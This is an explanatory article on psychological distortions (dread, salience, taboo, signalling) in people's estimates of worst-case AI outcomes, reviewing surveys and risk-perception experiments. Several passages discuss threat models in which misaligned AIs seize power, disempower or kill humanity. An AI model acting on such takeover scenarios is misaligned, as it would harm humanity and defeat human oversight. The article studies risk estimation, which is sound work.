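# How dread, taboo and salience distort estimates of worst-case AI outcomes

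## What counts as a distorted estimate of a worst-case AI outcome

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability of its worst possible outcomes. These commonly include human extinction, the permanent loss of human control over the future, and suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far. A person's estimate is informally called their p(doom), although people disagree about which of these outcomes the term covers. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI hazards, lists individual estimates from effectively zero to 99.9%.

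A distortion is a change in a stated probability caused by something other than evidence about the outcome, such as fear, a gripping story or the wish to fit in. Distortions can lower an estimate as well as raise it, and a low estimate needs as much explaining as a high one. Because no worst-case AI outcome has ever happened, nobody can check the estimates against a record, which makes it easy to suspect that other people's are distorted.

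### Where the question comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the question early and in detail in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He was working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence when he wrote it, and his draft is dated 31 August 2006. The final version appeared in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global catastrophic risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which also covers nuclear war, biological weapons and natural disasters.

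Yudkowsky applied findings from "heuristics and biases" research, the experimental study of systematic errors in judgment, to estimates of the odds of a global catastrophe. He saw reasons to expect errors in both directions. People may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it, yet a detailed story about a particular catastrophe can seem more likely than it is. He also criticized his own forecasting. He had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, but by the time he wrote the chapter he considered that statement "complete gibberish". He relied on general psychology because researchers had not yet built up an experimental literature on existential risks, the risks that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

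James Hughes wrote another chapter of the book, on millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats, and spoke on "millennialist cognitive biases" at the *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008) in Oxford that July. Millennialism is the belief, common to many cultures, that the present world will soon end or give way to a new one. The book therefore included contributors who suspected that people neglect catastrophe and others who suspected that people are drawn to it.

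Yudkowsky also warned that learning about biases can make people worse at changing their minds if they look for biases only in their opponents. He cited experiments by Taber and Lodge in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to bias than others because they could more easily counter arguments they disliked. A bias can help explain why someone is wrong, but finding one doesn't establish that they are. Yudkowsky advised refuting an opponent's factual errors first, and suggested that the psychology doesn't matter if there are none.

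### The outcomes and why their probabilities differ

Extinction means that no humans remain. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses control of its future and cannot regain it, whether or not anyone dies. The remaining outcome is called s-risk, short for suffering risk. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines s-risks in terms of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Such suffering might arise as a by-product of a huge project, from deliberate harm by powerful agents, or from processes that no agent controls.

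These outcomes can occur together or separately. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives examples. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals its makers did not intend, might wipe out humanity and leave no suffering behind, or it might then simulate many suffering alien civilisations. It might also keep humans as something like pets, without great misery but with no say over their future.

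Of the worst-case outcomes, extinction takes the longest argument to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even an unprecedented global disaster need not kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and some could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Disempowerment can happen gradually as people come to depend more on AI, without any single decisive incident.

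In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that there is about a 25% chance of literal human extinction if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival might lead them to do it. Someone who accepts his figure and gives takeover a 40% probability should give extinction through takeover 10% and takeover without extinction 30%. The same person might give an s-risk a fraction of 1%. These estimates are consistent with one another, and the person could report several of them as their p(doom).

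Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) found a similar ordering by a different method in *AI Reference Classes*. Freitas Groff collected sets of events to which an AI takeover or an AI-caused extinction might belong and derived starting probabilities from them. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the probability of extinction, though the exercise was rough and required many subjective choices.

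A single survey question can obscure which outcome respondents have in mind. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people attending a summit in February 2026 gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on the future. Two respondents could therefore agree on everything that will happen but give different probabilities because they define disempowerment differently.

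### Whose estimates people compare

Those 59 attendees, who were AI safety researchers and others working to prevent such outcomes, gave a median answer of 25%. The organisers cautioned that the sample probably overrepresents people who had already concluded that the risk deserves dedicated work.

Safety is one specialty within AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers from the wider field in late 2023, all of whom had published in leading venues. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within 100 years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%.

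Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Good Judgment Inc. recruits some of them from the top of its online geopolitical tournament, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and their accuracy has persisted over several years. But their record concerns geopolitics, and nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to questions about AI at the end of the century.

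Pollsters usually ask the general public about worry, which is hard to convert into a probability. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents warn of a moderate risk. The public is sometimes less alarmed than experts and superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), members of the public gave a median probability of 35% to an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. AI experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%.

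A gap between two groups' estimates does not by itself mean that either is distorted. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of a talk at Harvard gave a median in the 40–60% range on a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added a condition about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in. They also asked more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and the advances in AI are a good reason to give a higher number.

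### Probability, severity and priority

People arguing about p(doom) often confuse how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be and how much anyone should do about it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, and she works only on preventing it. Her choice of job doesn't show that her estimate is distorted, even if a critic sees it as a symptom of obsession. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million deaths in expectation, more than the 60 million that Yudkowsky gives for the Second World War. She may also believe that few others work on the problem, or that her skills suit it. Similarly, a man who puts the chance at 50% and spends his life on something else isn't necessarily confused, since he may see no way to change the result.

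Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about governments and companies in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still act differently because they differ in values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. People can also disagree widely about a probability and still have the same priorities. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, thinks the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of extinction after a takeover should not change a person's actions much, because a takeover would be a disaster either way.

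Some famous errors affect how people judge the severity of an outcome but not its probability. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope neglect. It may well explain why people care too little about extinction, but someone can make this mistake and still have a sound estimate of how likely extinction is.

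### Checks that work without a track record

The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In one study that Yudkowsky reports, people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges they felt 98% sure contained the answer. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6% did. The experimenters could measure this overconfidence only because they knew the answers.

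Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against a count of past outcomes, because extinction can happen at most once and would leave nobody to count it. Our survival so far is also weak evidence of safety, because observers can only exist in worlds that have survived. Sarma and colleagues report that people forecasting advanced AI in general lack resolved forecasts to calibrate against. They also find that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about risk, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some of those conclusions must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

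Researchers can look for signs that something other than evidence has moved an estimate. One sign is an answer that changes with irrelevant features of the question. Tversky and Kahneman had subjects watch a wheel stop at 15 or 65, then guess what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guesses were 25 and 45. For human extinction, changing the answer format from percentages to "1 in X" moved the median estimate by a factor of 750,000, according to a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025). When an irrelevant change moves the answer, at least one of the answers is wrong, but the shift doesn't show which. The change must also really be irrelevant. "Extinction" and "extinction or disempowerment" are different questions and should get different answers.

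Probabilities should also be consistent with one another. The chance of A and B together can never exceed the chance of A, yet professional analysts at a forecasting congress broke this rule. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group gave significantly higher probabilities to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break. Similarly, extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction through AI by any route, and extinction within 100 years cannot be more likely than extinction at any time. Greenblatt's estimate is roughly consistent. He attributes about 15 percentage points to industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable, 4 to AIs that want to kill people and 5 to the takeover itself, which comes close to his total of 25%. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, because the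 same bad assumption may affect every part equally.

People who estimate the odds of an AI disaster usually make short-term forecasts too, and those can be checked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a group in which three-quarters had given more than a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecast on benchmarks of AI research and development was mostly accurate. This is some evidence against the idea that people who are alarmed about AI misjudge it in general. But it does little to support their estimates of extinction risk, because those depend on how AIs with great power would behave and how societies would respond.

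The last check concerns revisions. A probability should move when evidence arrives, and by an amount that the evidence justifies. In the Forecasting Research Institute panel, the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Imagine one person who holds both figures and, to keep the sum simple, ignores the scenarios in between. With a probability q of rapid progress, that person's overall estimate must be

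q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%.

At q = 25% the estimate is 4%. If news of faster progress raises q to 50%, the estimate should rise to 6%. A jump to 30% would need a further reason, and so would leaving it at 4%. The same arithmetic implies that people should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects to be more worried in a year simply because there will be more evidence should be more worried already.

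### Four suspected causes

Dread is the feeling people have about hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. It could raise estimates through the affect heuristic, the habit of judging how likely or harmful something is by how it feels. Finucane and colleagues, whose work Yudkowsky summarises, found that people judged a technology safer after hearing good news about its benefits, although they had been told nothing about its risks. The same mechanism that leads a frightened person to overestimate the risk from AI may therefore lead an enthusiast to underestimate it. Yudkowsky reports that AI, from which he expected the largest benefits of all, at first gave him "not the least anxiety". Dread can also lower an estimate directly, when people find a prospect unbearable and look for reasons why it won't happen.

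Salience is how readily an outcome comes to mind. Combs and Slovic found that errors in people's estimates of causes of death correlated strongly, at 0.85 and 0.89, with selective reporting in two newspapers. Films about murderous robots could inflate estimates of AI catastrophe in the same way. But people have no memories of an unprecedented event, so they may underestimate it. People who live on flood plains, for example, tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. People also tend to underestimate the combined probability of many small risks. Seven independent dangers of 10% each give a 52% chance that at least one occurs. People may thus give too much weight to a single vivid route to disaster and too little to the many less vivid ones.

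A taboo is a social rule against stating, asking about or quantifying something. Yudkowsky's chapter has less evidence on taboo, and the case rests more on reasoning. He worried that if suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, no scientist would ever suggest one. Published estimates would then be too low. Silence could equally raise estimates, because people can't refute an argument they aren't allowed to discuss, and those who know that others are withholding something may imagine worse than the truth.

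Social signalling can push estimates up or down, depending on whether a person's circle sees concern about AI as the mark of a serious person or of a crank. Yudkowsky cites evidence relevant to the downward pressure. In experiments by Latané and Darley, 75% of people alone in a room reported smoke coming from under a door, but only 10% did when two confederates of the experimenters sat there and ignored it. Bystanders look to one another for signs of alarm while trying to appear calm themselves, and each takes the others' calm as evidence that there is no danger.

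Dread and salience change what a person believes, while taboo and signalling may change only what they are willing to write down. If so, their anonymous answer should differ from their public one. The two effects become harder to separate over time, because people who hear only socially acceptable estimates will reasonably treat them as evidence of what others think.

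## Dread and what it does to judgments of risk

Psychologists began to measure dread in the 1970s, while trying to explain why people fear some technologies far more than others that kill more people. In 1969 Chauncey Starr had used economic data to infer how much danger society accepts in exchange for a given benefit. He concluded that people tolerate risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with similar benefits, such as food preservatives. But Starr had to assume that society had already found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted such assumptions, so in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978) they asked people for their judgments directly.

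### Rating hazards

Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon and included members' husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. In both versions, some participants judged only the risk of dying and others only the benefit to society. They gave 10 points to the item with the least risk or benefit and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. The table shows the average ratings for three items in 2013.

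| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Immediate to delayed harm | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
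| Common to dreaded | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Mishap never fatal to always fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, people tend to see the hazards they call voluntary as controllable and well known too. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many ratings, reduced the nine scales to two main factors. The dread factor combines catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and gut-level dread, and in later studies it also included lack of control. The unknown factor covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear reactors score high on both factors. Nerve gas scores high only on dread, microwave ovens scored high only on the unknown factor, and bicycles score low on both.

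Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two factors, though dread had become more influential. Their participants ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as people had in the 1970s, with a correlation of 0.83.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in their review, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, that dread is the most important factor for predicting laypeople's judgments. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. Dread's link with demands for action may be less stable than its link with perceived risk. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated highest, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relation between perceived risk and desired reduction. Their participants gave handguns the highest risk score but still judged the present level of risk roughly acceptable.

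When researchers asked laypeople to estimate annual deaths from each hazard, the answers were fairly close to technical estimates, as Slovic and colleagues note. The same people's risk ratings differed from their death estimates because they also considered factors such as catastrophic potential and threats to future generations, so a risk score in these studies is not a probability. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely. This may explain part of the disagreement over radiation. According to *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012), the public sees nuclear power as riskier than most radiation experts do, but sees medical X-rays and radon gas as less risky.

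According to a first-person account of the research on the blog Ethical Psychology, the team was surprised that strong opponents of nuclear power believed it killed very few people in a typical year. The opponents were worried about a catastrophe. In *Rating the Risks*, published in 1979, almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. Dread could have accompanied a sensible estimate of ordinary deaths and a strong aversion to the rare disaster. It could also have inflated people's idea of how bad a disaster would be, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether it did.

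The experts in these studies could use death statistics, but people estimating the odds of extinction cannot. Slovic and colleagues ask whether experts have the same difficulties as laypeople when they must go beyond hard evidence. Experts' resistance to dread when judging the risk of power mowers is therefore weak evidence that they would resist it when judging the risk of AI takeover.

Most of the psychometric results also compare participants' average ratings of different hazards, whereas arguments about p(doom) are between individuals who disagree about a single hazard. Slovic and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 95 laypeople to see whether those who dreaded a hazard more than others did also thought it riskier. The correlation reached 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. Careless answers and differences in how people use the scales can hide a real link, but this is thin evidence that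 dread explains why one person puts p(doom) at 1% and another at 50%.

Dread also changes how people interpret accidents. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths, yet it led to stricter regulation and reduced reactor operation around the world. Slovic and colleagues had 78 students rate how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would signal to society that similar or worse accidents were coming. These ratings correlated 0.92 with a combination of the dread and unknown factors. A strong reaction to a small accident can be reasonable if the accident reveals that engineers don't understand the technology. Someone who raises their p(doom) after a minor AI incident may therefore be responding to evidence.

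### Strong feelings and small probabilities

The affect heuristic holds that people judge risks by how they feel. If so, they should tend to see the technologies they like as both useful and safe. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) report in *Perception gaps in risk, benefit, and value between experts and public* that studies of several technologies have found this inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They suggest that people align the two judgments to avoid mixed feelings. But a powerful technology can easily be both very useful and very dangerous.

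The pattern is not universal. *How safe is safe enough?* found little systematic relation between risks and benefits across the 30 items, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found none, although different people supplied the risk and benefit scores. Tiemann and Tiemann, whose 1983 study Slovic and colleagues review, found that some people saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk, while others saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Many people who worry about AI describe it in the second way.

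In a 2003 article on terrorism, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another effect, which he called probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. They might give up almost as much to remove a 1% chance of disaster as a 10% chance. They could still estimate the probability accurately if asked, but they fail to use it.

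In the best-known example of harm caused by dread, many Americans avoided flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and drove instead, although driving is much more dangerous. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the switch caused about 1,595 additional road deaths, as McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025) report in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*. He attributed the switch to a failure to assess the relative risks and called for better public information.

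But road deaths only show how people behaved, and they could have behaved that way for several reasons. Some may have greatly overestimated the chance of another hijacking. Others may have known it was tiny and still found the thought of dying in one intolerable, or may simply have disliked the new airport queues. To find out whether dread changes people's probability estimates, researchers have to ask for those estimates.

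### Fear, anger and the odds of an attack

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports a national field experiment that Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran soon after the September 11 attacks, with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. In pilot tests, the researchers had identified news coverage of the attacks that made viewers afraid and other coverage that made them angry (their account is reproduced in Schneier's *Security Perception*, 2008). They used such material to induce one emotion or the other, then compared people's judgments of risk.

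Fear raised the estimates and anger lowered them. The same pattern appeared among people who were already fearful or angry before the experiment. Lerner and colleagues had predicted it from appraisal-tendency theory, which holds that people see a situation differently depending on which emotion they feel. Fear goes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger goes with a sense of certainty and control. A general bad feeling about terrorism can't explain the result, because fear and anger are both unpleasant but moved the estimates in opposite directions.

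*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a November 2001 survey in which 973 people estimated the probability of five terror-related events, such as being injured in an attack, over the following 12 months. They also estimated the probability of three routine risks, such as being a victim of other violent crime. Distance from the World Trade Center was related to the terror estimates but not to the routine ones, so living nearby did not simply make people more pessimistic in general.

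Respondents put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). Lerner called this "an overwhelming overestimation of risk". Even the lower figure implied that terrorism would directly affect more than 50 million Americans in a year. The two figures are also inconsistent, because in a representative sample, people's average estimate of their own risk should roughly equal their estimate for the average American. Respondents may have exaggerated the danger to the country while feeling safer than most themselves.

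The experiment is the strongest evidence that dread can change the probability people state, as well as their wish to avoid an outcome. However, the frightening and infuriating news reports may have differed in the information they contained as well as the feelings they aroused, which could also explain the result. The link between risk estimates and the emotions people already felt could run the other way, since people who already believed that an attack was likely had good reason to be afraid. Each half of the study helps to make up for the other's weakness, and their results agree.

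Men were also less pessimistic than women, and emotion explained 60 to 80% of the difference between their estimates. This is a useful precedent for disagreements about AI, because it suggests that two groups with access to the same news can give different probabilities largely because they feel differently about it. It doesn't show whose feelings lead to better estimates. Here the public was much too pessimistic, so the less fearful answers were probably closer to the truth, but where people underestimate a danger, more fear could improve their estimates.

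Anger may also distort judgment. Medical News Today (2005) reports that in a follow-up study, angry people tended to be overconfident that anti-terror programmes would work, and that Fischhoff advised people to monitor their emotions when judging such policies. If AI arouses similar reactions, someone angry at AI companies might give a lower probability of disaster than someone afraid of what the companies are building. The size of the effect can't be assumed to carry over to p(doom), because Lerner's respondents had just watched a real attack and were judging the next 12 months, while an AI catastrophe has no precedent and may lie decades away.

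### Two defences of dread

Some researchers think it is not a mistake to dread a disaster more than deaths spread steadily over time. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argue that losing many people at once does more damage to a population than losing the same number gradually. Victims who die young also leave no children, so the loss continues into later generations.

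The simplest example from Bodemer and colleagues has 40 people, ten in each of four age groups, and only the young adults have children. If a disaster kills five young adults at once, the population falls to 35 and, in the next step, to 30, because fewer children are born. If a disease kills the five one at a time, the population declines to the same level over several steps. Bodemer and colleagues add up the people alive at each step and find that the sudden disaster takes away 20 more person-years (years of life summed over everyone in the population).

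They then ran larger simulations. One began with 160 people, and half of an age group died either immediately or over ten years. Another used the age structure of the United States in 2010. A third used a standard model from ecology, in which a disaster killed 30% of a group of 100. Over a century, the sudden disaster caused the loss of 906 more person-years than the gradual one if the population was growing, 355 more if it was stable and 137 more if it was shrinking. In the small population, the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed when the victims were past childbearing age.

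The result arises partly because the disaster in each comparison kills all its victims at the start, while the gradual hazard spreads its deaths over ten years, so the hazard's victims live longer on average. That is a real difference in harm, but it would disappear if the disaster came at the end of the period.

McNamara and colleagues agree that evolution should make some kinds of death weigh more than others, but they raise a different objection, that person-years are the wrong measure because natural selection acts on genes. They therefore consider the N people who carry a particular version of a gene that influences behaviour towards risk. These carriers reproduce at rate R and die from independent causes, such as individual accidents, at rate M_D. Occasional catastrophes strike at an average rate λ, and each kills a proportion p of the carriers.

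A catastrophe multiplies N by 1 − p. Repeated multiplication is easier to handle with logarithms, where it becomes addition, so each catastrophe adds ln(1 − p), a negative number, to ln N. The long-run growth rate of the gene is then

r = R − M_D + λ ln(1 − p).

The average death rate from catastrophes is M_C = λp. If it mattered as much as independent deaths, the growth rate would be R − M_D − M_C. Instead, substituting λ = M_C/p gives

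r = R − (M_D + αM_C), where α = −ln(1 − p)/p.

The factor α is the weight of a death in a catastrophe relative to an independent death. It is about 1.05 if the catastrophe kills 10% of the carriers, 1.53 at 60%, and 2.56 at 90%. For example, a catastrophe that comes every 20 years on average and kills 60% of carriers causes an average death rate of 3% a year, but it slows the gene's growth as much as independent deaths at about 4.6% a year.

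This formula justifies giving a catastrophe extra weight without raising its probability. The rate λ is the same whether the event kills a tenth of the carriers or nine-tenths. Suppose a woman believes there is a 2% chance of an AI disaster that would kill 90% of humanity. The expected share of humanity killed is 1.8%, and with α at 2.56 she might try as hard to prevent the disaster as she would an independent 4.6% risk of death. But she should still estimate the probability of the disaster at 2%. If dread makes her say 5%, she is making an error, though the evolutionary argument may explain it.

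The argument is also little help in judging how much people today should dread extinction. As p approaches 1, α grows without limit because a gene with no surviving carriers can never recover, so the formula gives extinction no finite weight. McNamara and colleagues point out that avoiding planes makes no evolutionary sense today unless a person is travelling with a substantial proportion of their close kin. Their account also holds only if past disasters struck many carriers of the same gene together, which depends on how early human groups mixed and whether they shared weather.

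### Where fear levels off

Experiments in *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) suggest that dread stops increasing quite early as the number of deaths rises, so extinction is not necessarily the most dreaded outcome or the most overestimated. The researchers told participants that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town, and asked how afraid they would be on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but practically the same for 1,000 as for 100.

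The participants could tell the numbers apart, since they were more upset by losing 1,000 euros than by losing 100. Other participants named the death toll that would frighten them most, and the median was 100. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think this reflects the size of a typical social circle, which had a median of 77 people in one of their samples. For our ancestors, losing everyone they knew might have meant almost certain death, and further deaths among strangers would have added little to the danger.

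Fear also depended on who was at risk. German students rated their fear of a deadly disease at 5.6 when it threatened people in Germany and at 3.5 when it threatened people in Egypt. The number of deaths made no significant difference to their fear when the disease threatened Egypt. Future generations and artificial minds are even further from most people's social circles, so an s-risk might arouse less fear than a local epidemic even though it would be far worse.

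These experiments measured fear, not probability estimates. They also covered no more than 1,000 deaths, and people might react differently to the end of humanity than to a very large accident. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that fear grows in proportion to an outcome's size. Dread may affect estimates of a disaster that kills a few hundred people as much as it affects estimates of AI catastrophe.

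Fear of death can also make people turn away from a risk. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, often by minimising or rejecting the message that reminded them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, in every demographic group, existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise people. Messages about jobs and children did best.

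A message can fail to mobilise people for many reasons, including disbelief, helplessness or the feeling that other problems are more urgent. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people struggle to grasp exponential growth and to relate to dangers outside their own experience. They also want the public to support regulation, so their test measured what would help a campaign. It didn't measure whether reminders of death lower people's estimates of extinction risk, which is plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

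### How people rate AI hazards

The nearest thing to a psychometric study of AI catastrophe is by Brauner and colleagues, who compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany. Each participant rated 15 scenarios of what AI might do within ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71. They rated each scenario's likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100% to +100%. A negative likelihood score means that people lean towards thinking the event won't happen, so the scores can't be read as probabilities.

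The public gave the statement that AI "destroys humanity" an average likelihood rating of −19.8%, while the experts gave it −76.0%. For AI that humans can no longer control, the averages were +18.1% among the public and −24.2% among the experts. Across the 71 scenarios as a whole, however, the experts gave higher likelihood ratings, so the public was not generally more inclined to expect dramatic change. The public's ratings were higher only for certain outcomes, including several of the most frightening.

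Dread could explain the public's higher estimates, but there are other explanations. The public's ratings were closer to the middle of the scale, so people who were unsure about everything would seem to rate an outcome as relatively likely if experts firmly rejected it. The experts may have known more about what AI could do in ten years, or may have had professional reasons to dismiss the idea. Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts would have judged any one of them.

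The experts also rated the destruction of humanity as worse than the public did, at −80.8% for overall value against −43.4%. Yet they did not give it a higher likelihood, as they would have if seeing an outcome as worse automatically made it seem likelier. So people can regard an outcome as extremely bad and still think it very unlikely.

The ratings do fit the affect heuristic in another respect. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. Perceived risk correlated only weakly with perceived likelihood, at 0.21 among the public and a statistically insignificant 0.14 among experts. People's general feeling about AI thus seems to shape how good or bad they think it is much more than what they expect to happen.

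A survey of 403 Americans in October 2025 also points to a general feeling. Travis M. asked them how concerned they were about 16 issues, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence, and reported the results in *Study Report* on the website Clearer Thinking. One underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers, so people who worried about one issue tended to worry about the rest. Some of this could come from some people habitually choosing high or low numbers on any scale. How much people said they knew about AI made no detectable difference to their concern.

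They were least worried, by a clear margin, about AI itself suffering. Some s-risks involve suffering in artificial minds, so this is a hint that the public may dread one of the worst-case outcomes much less than the others. People may also think such suffering is impossible or doesn't matter.

Neither survey included a dread scale, and neither sampled AI safety researchers as a group. Nobody appears to have measured dread in the people whose estimates of p(doom) attract the most attention. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that members of the AI safety community are unusually able to engage with reminders of death, and suggest studying this in future research. People in that community might give high estimates because they feel more dread than others, or because they feel less and can follow an argument to a conclusion that others avoid.

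## Experiments with vivid scenarios and persuasive arguments

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even when the event arouses no dread. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did students who imagined Gerald Ford winning. They had learned nothing new about either candidate, so the difference was a distortion.

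Carroll attributed the result to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. This often works, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. But nobody can recall examples of an event that has never happened, so people try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems likely if they find a compelling story, and nearly impossible if they can't think of one. A compelling story can also make it harder to think of others that end differently.

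How easily people can imagine examples also affects how they treat small probabilities. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes experiments with mock jurors in murder cases. When the jurors could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match the sample, they gave more weight to the defendant's claim that the match was a coincidence.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely, as Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues showed in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985). Students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, then thought themselves more likely to catch it. Others tried to imagine a disease with symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. They thought themselves less likely to catch it than students who had only read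 the description.

Some s-risks are much harder to picture than a diseased liver. People can borrow images of extinction from films and past wars, but nobody has witnessed vast numbers of artificial minds suffering. If Sherman and colleagues' finding carries over, newcomers who try and fail to imagine such an outcome may give it a lower probability than if they had never tried. Gradual disempowerment may also seem unlikely because it has no decisive scene to picture. Researchers who have thought about these outcomes for years can picture them more easily, and that ease might raise their estimates without any new evidence. Nobody seems to have tested either effect on estimates of worst-case AI outcomes.

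If knowledgeable people search hard for a way an outcome could come about and find none, they should lower their estimate of its probability. But an outcome can be hard to picture even when the path to it is simple, and in that case the difficulty of picturing it is not evidence against it.

### Why a detailed disaster can seem likelier

Adding detail to a prediction can't make it more likely, but it often makes it more convincing. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about disasters in the following year. Half of them estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000, and their average was 3.1%. Every flood of the second kind is also a flood of the first kind, so the second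 can't be more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

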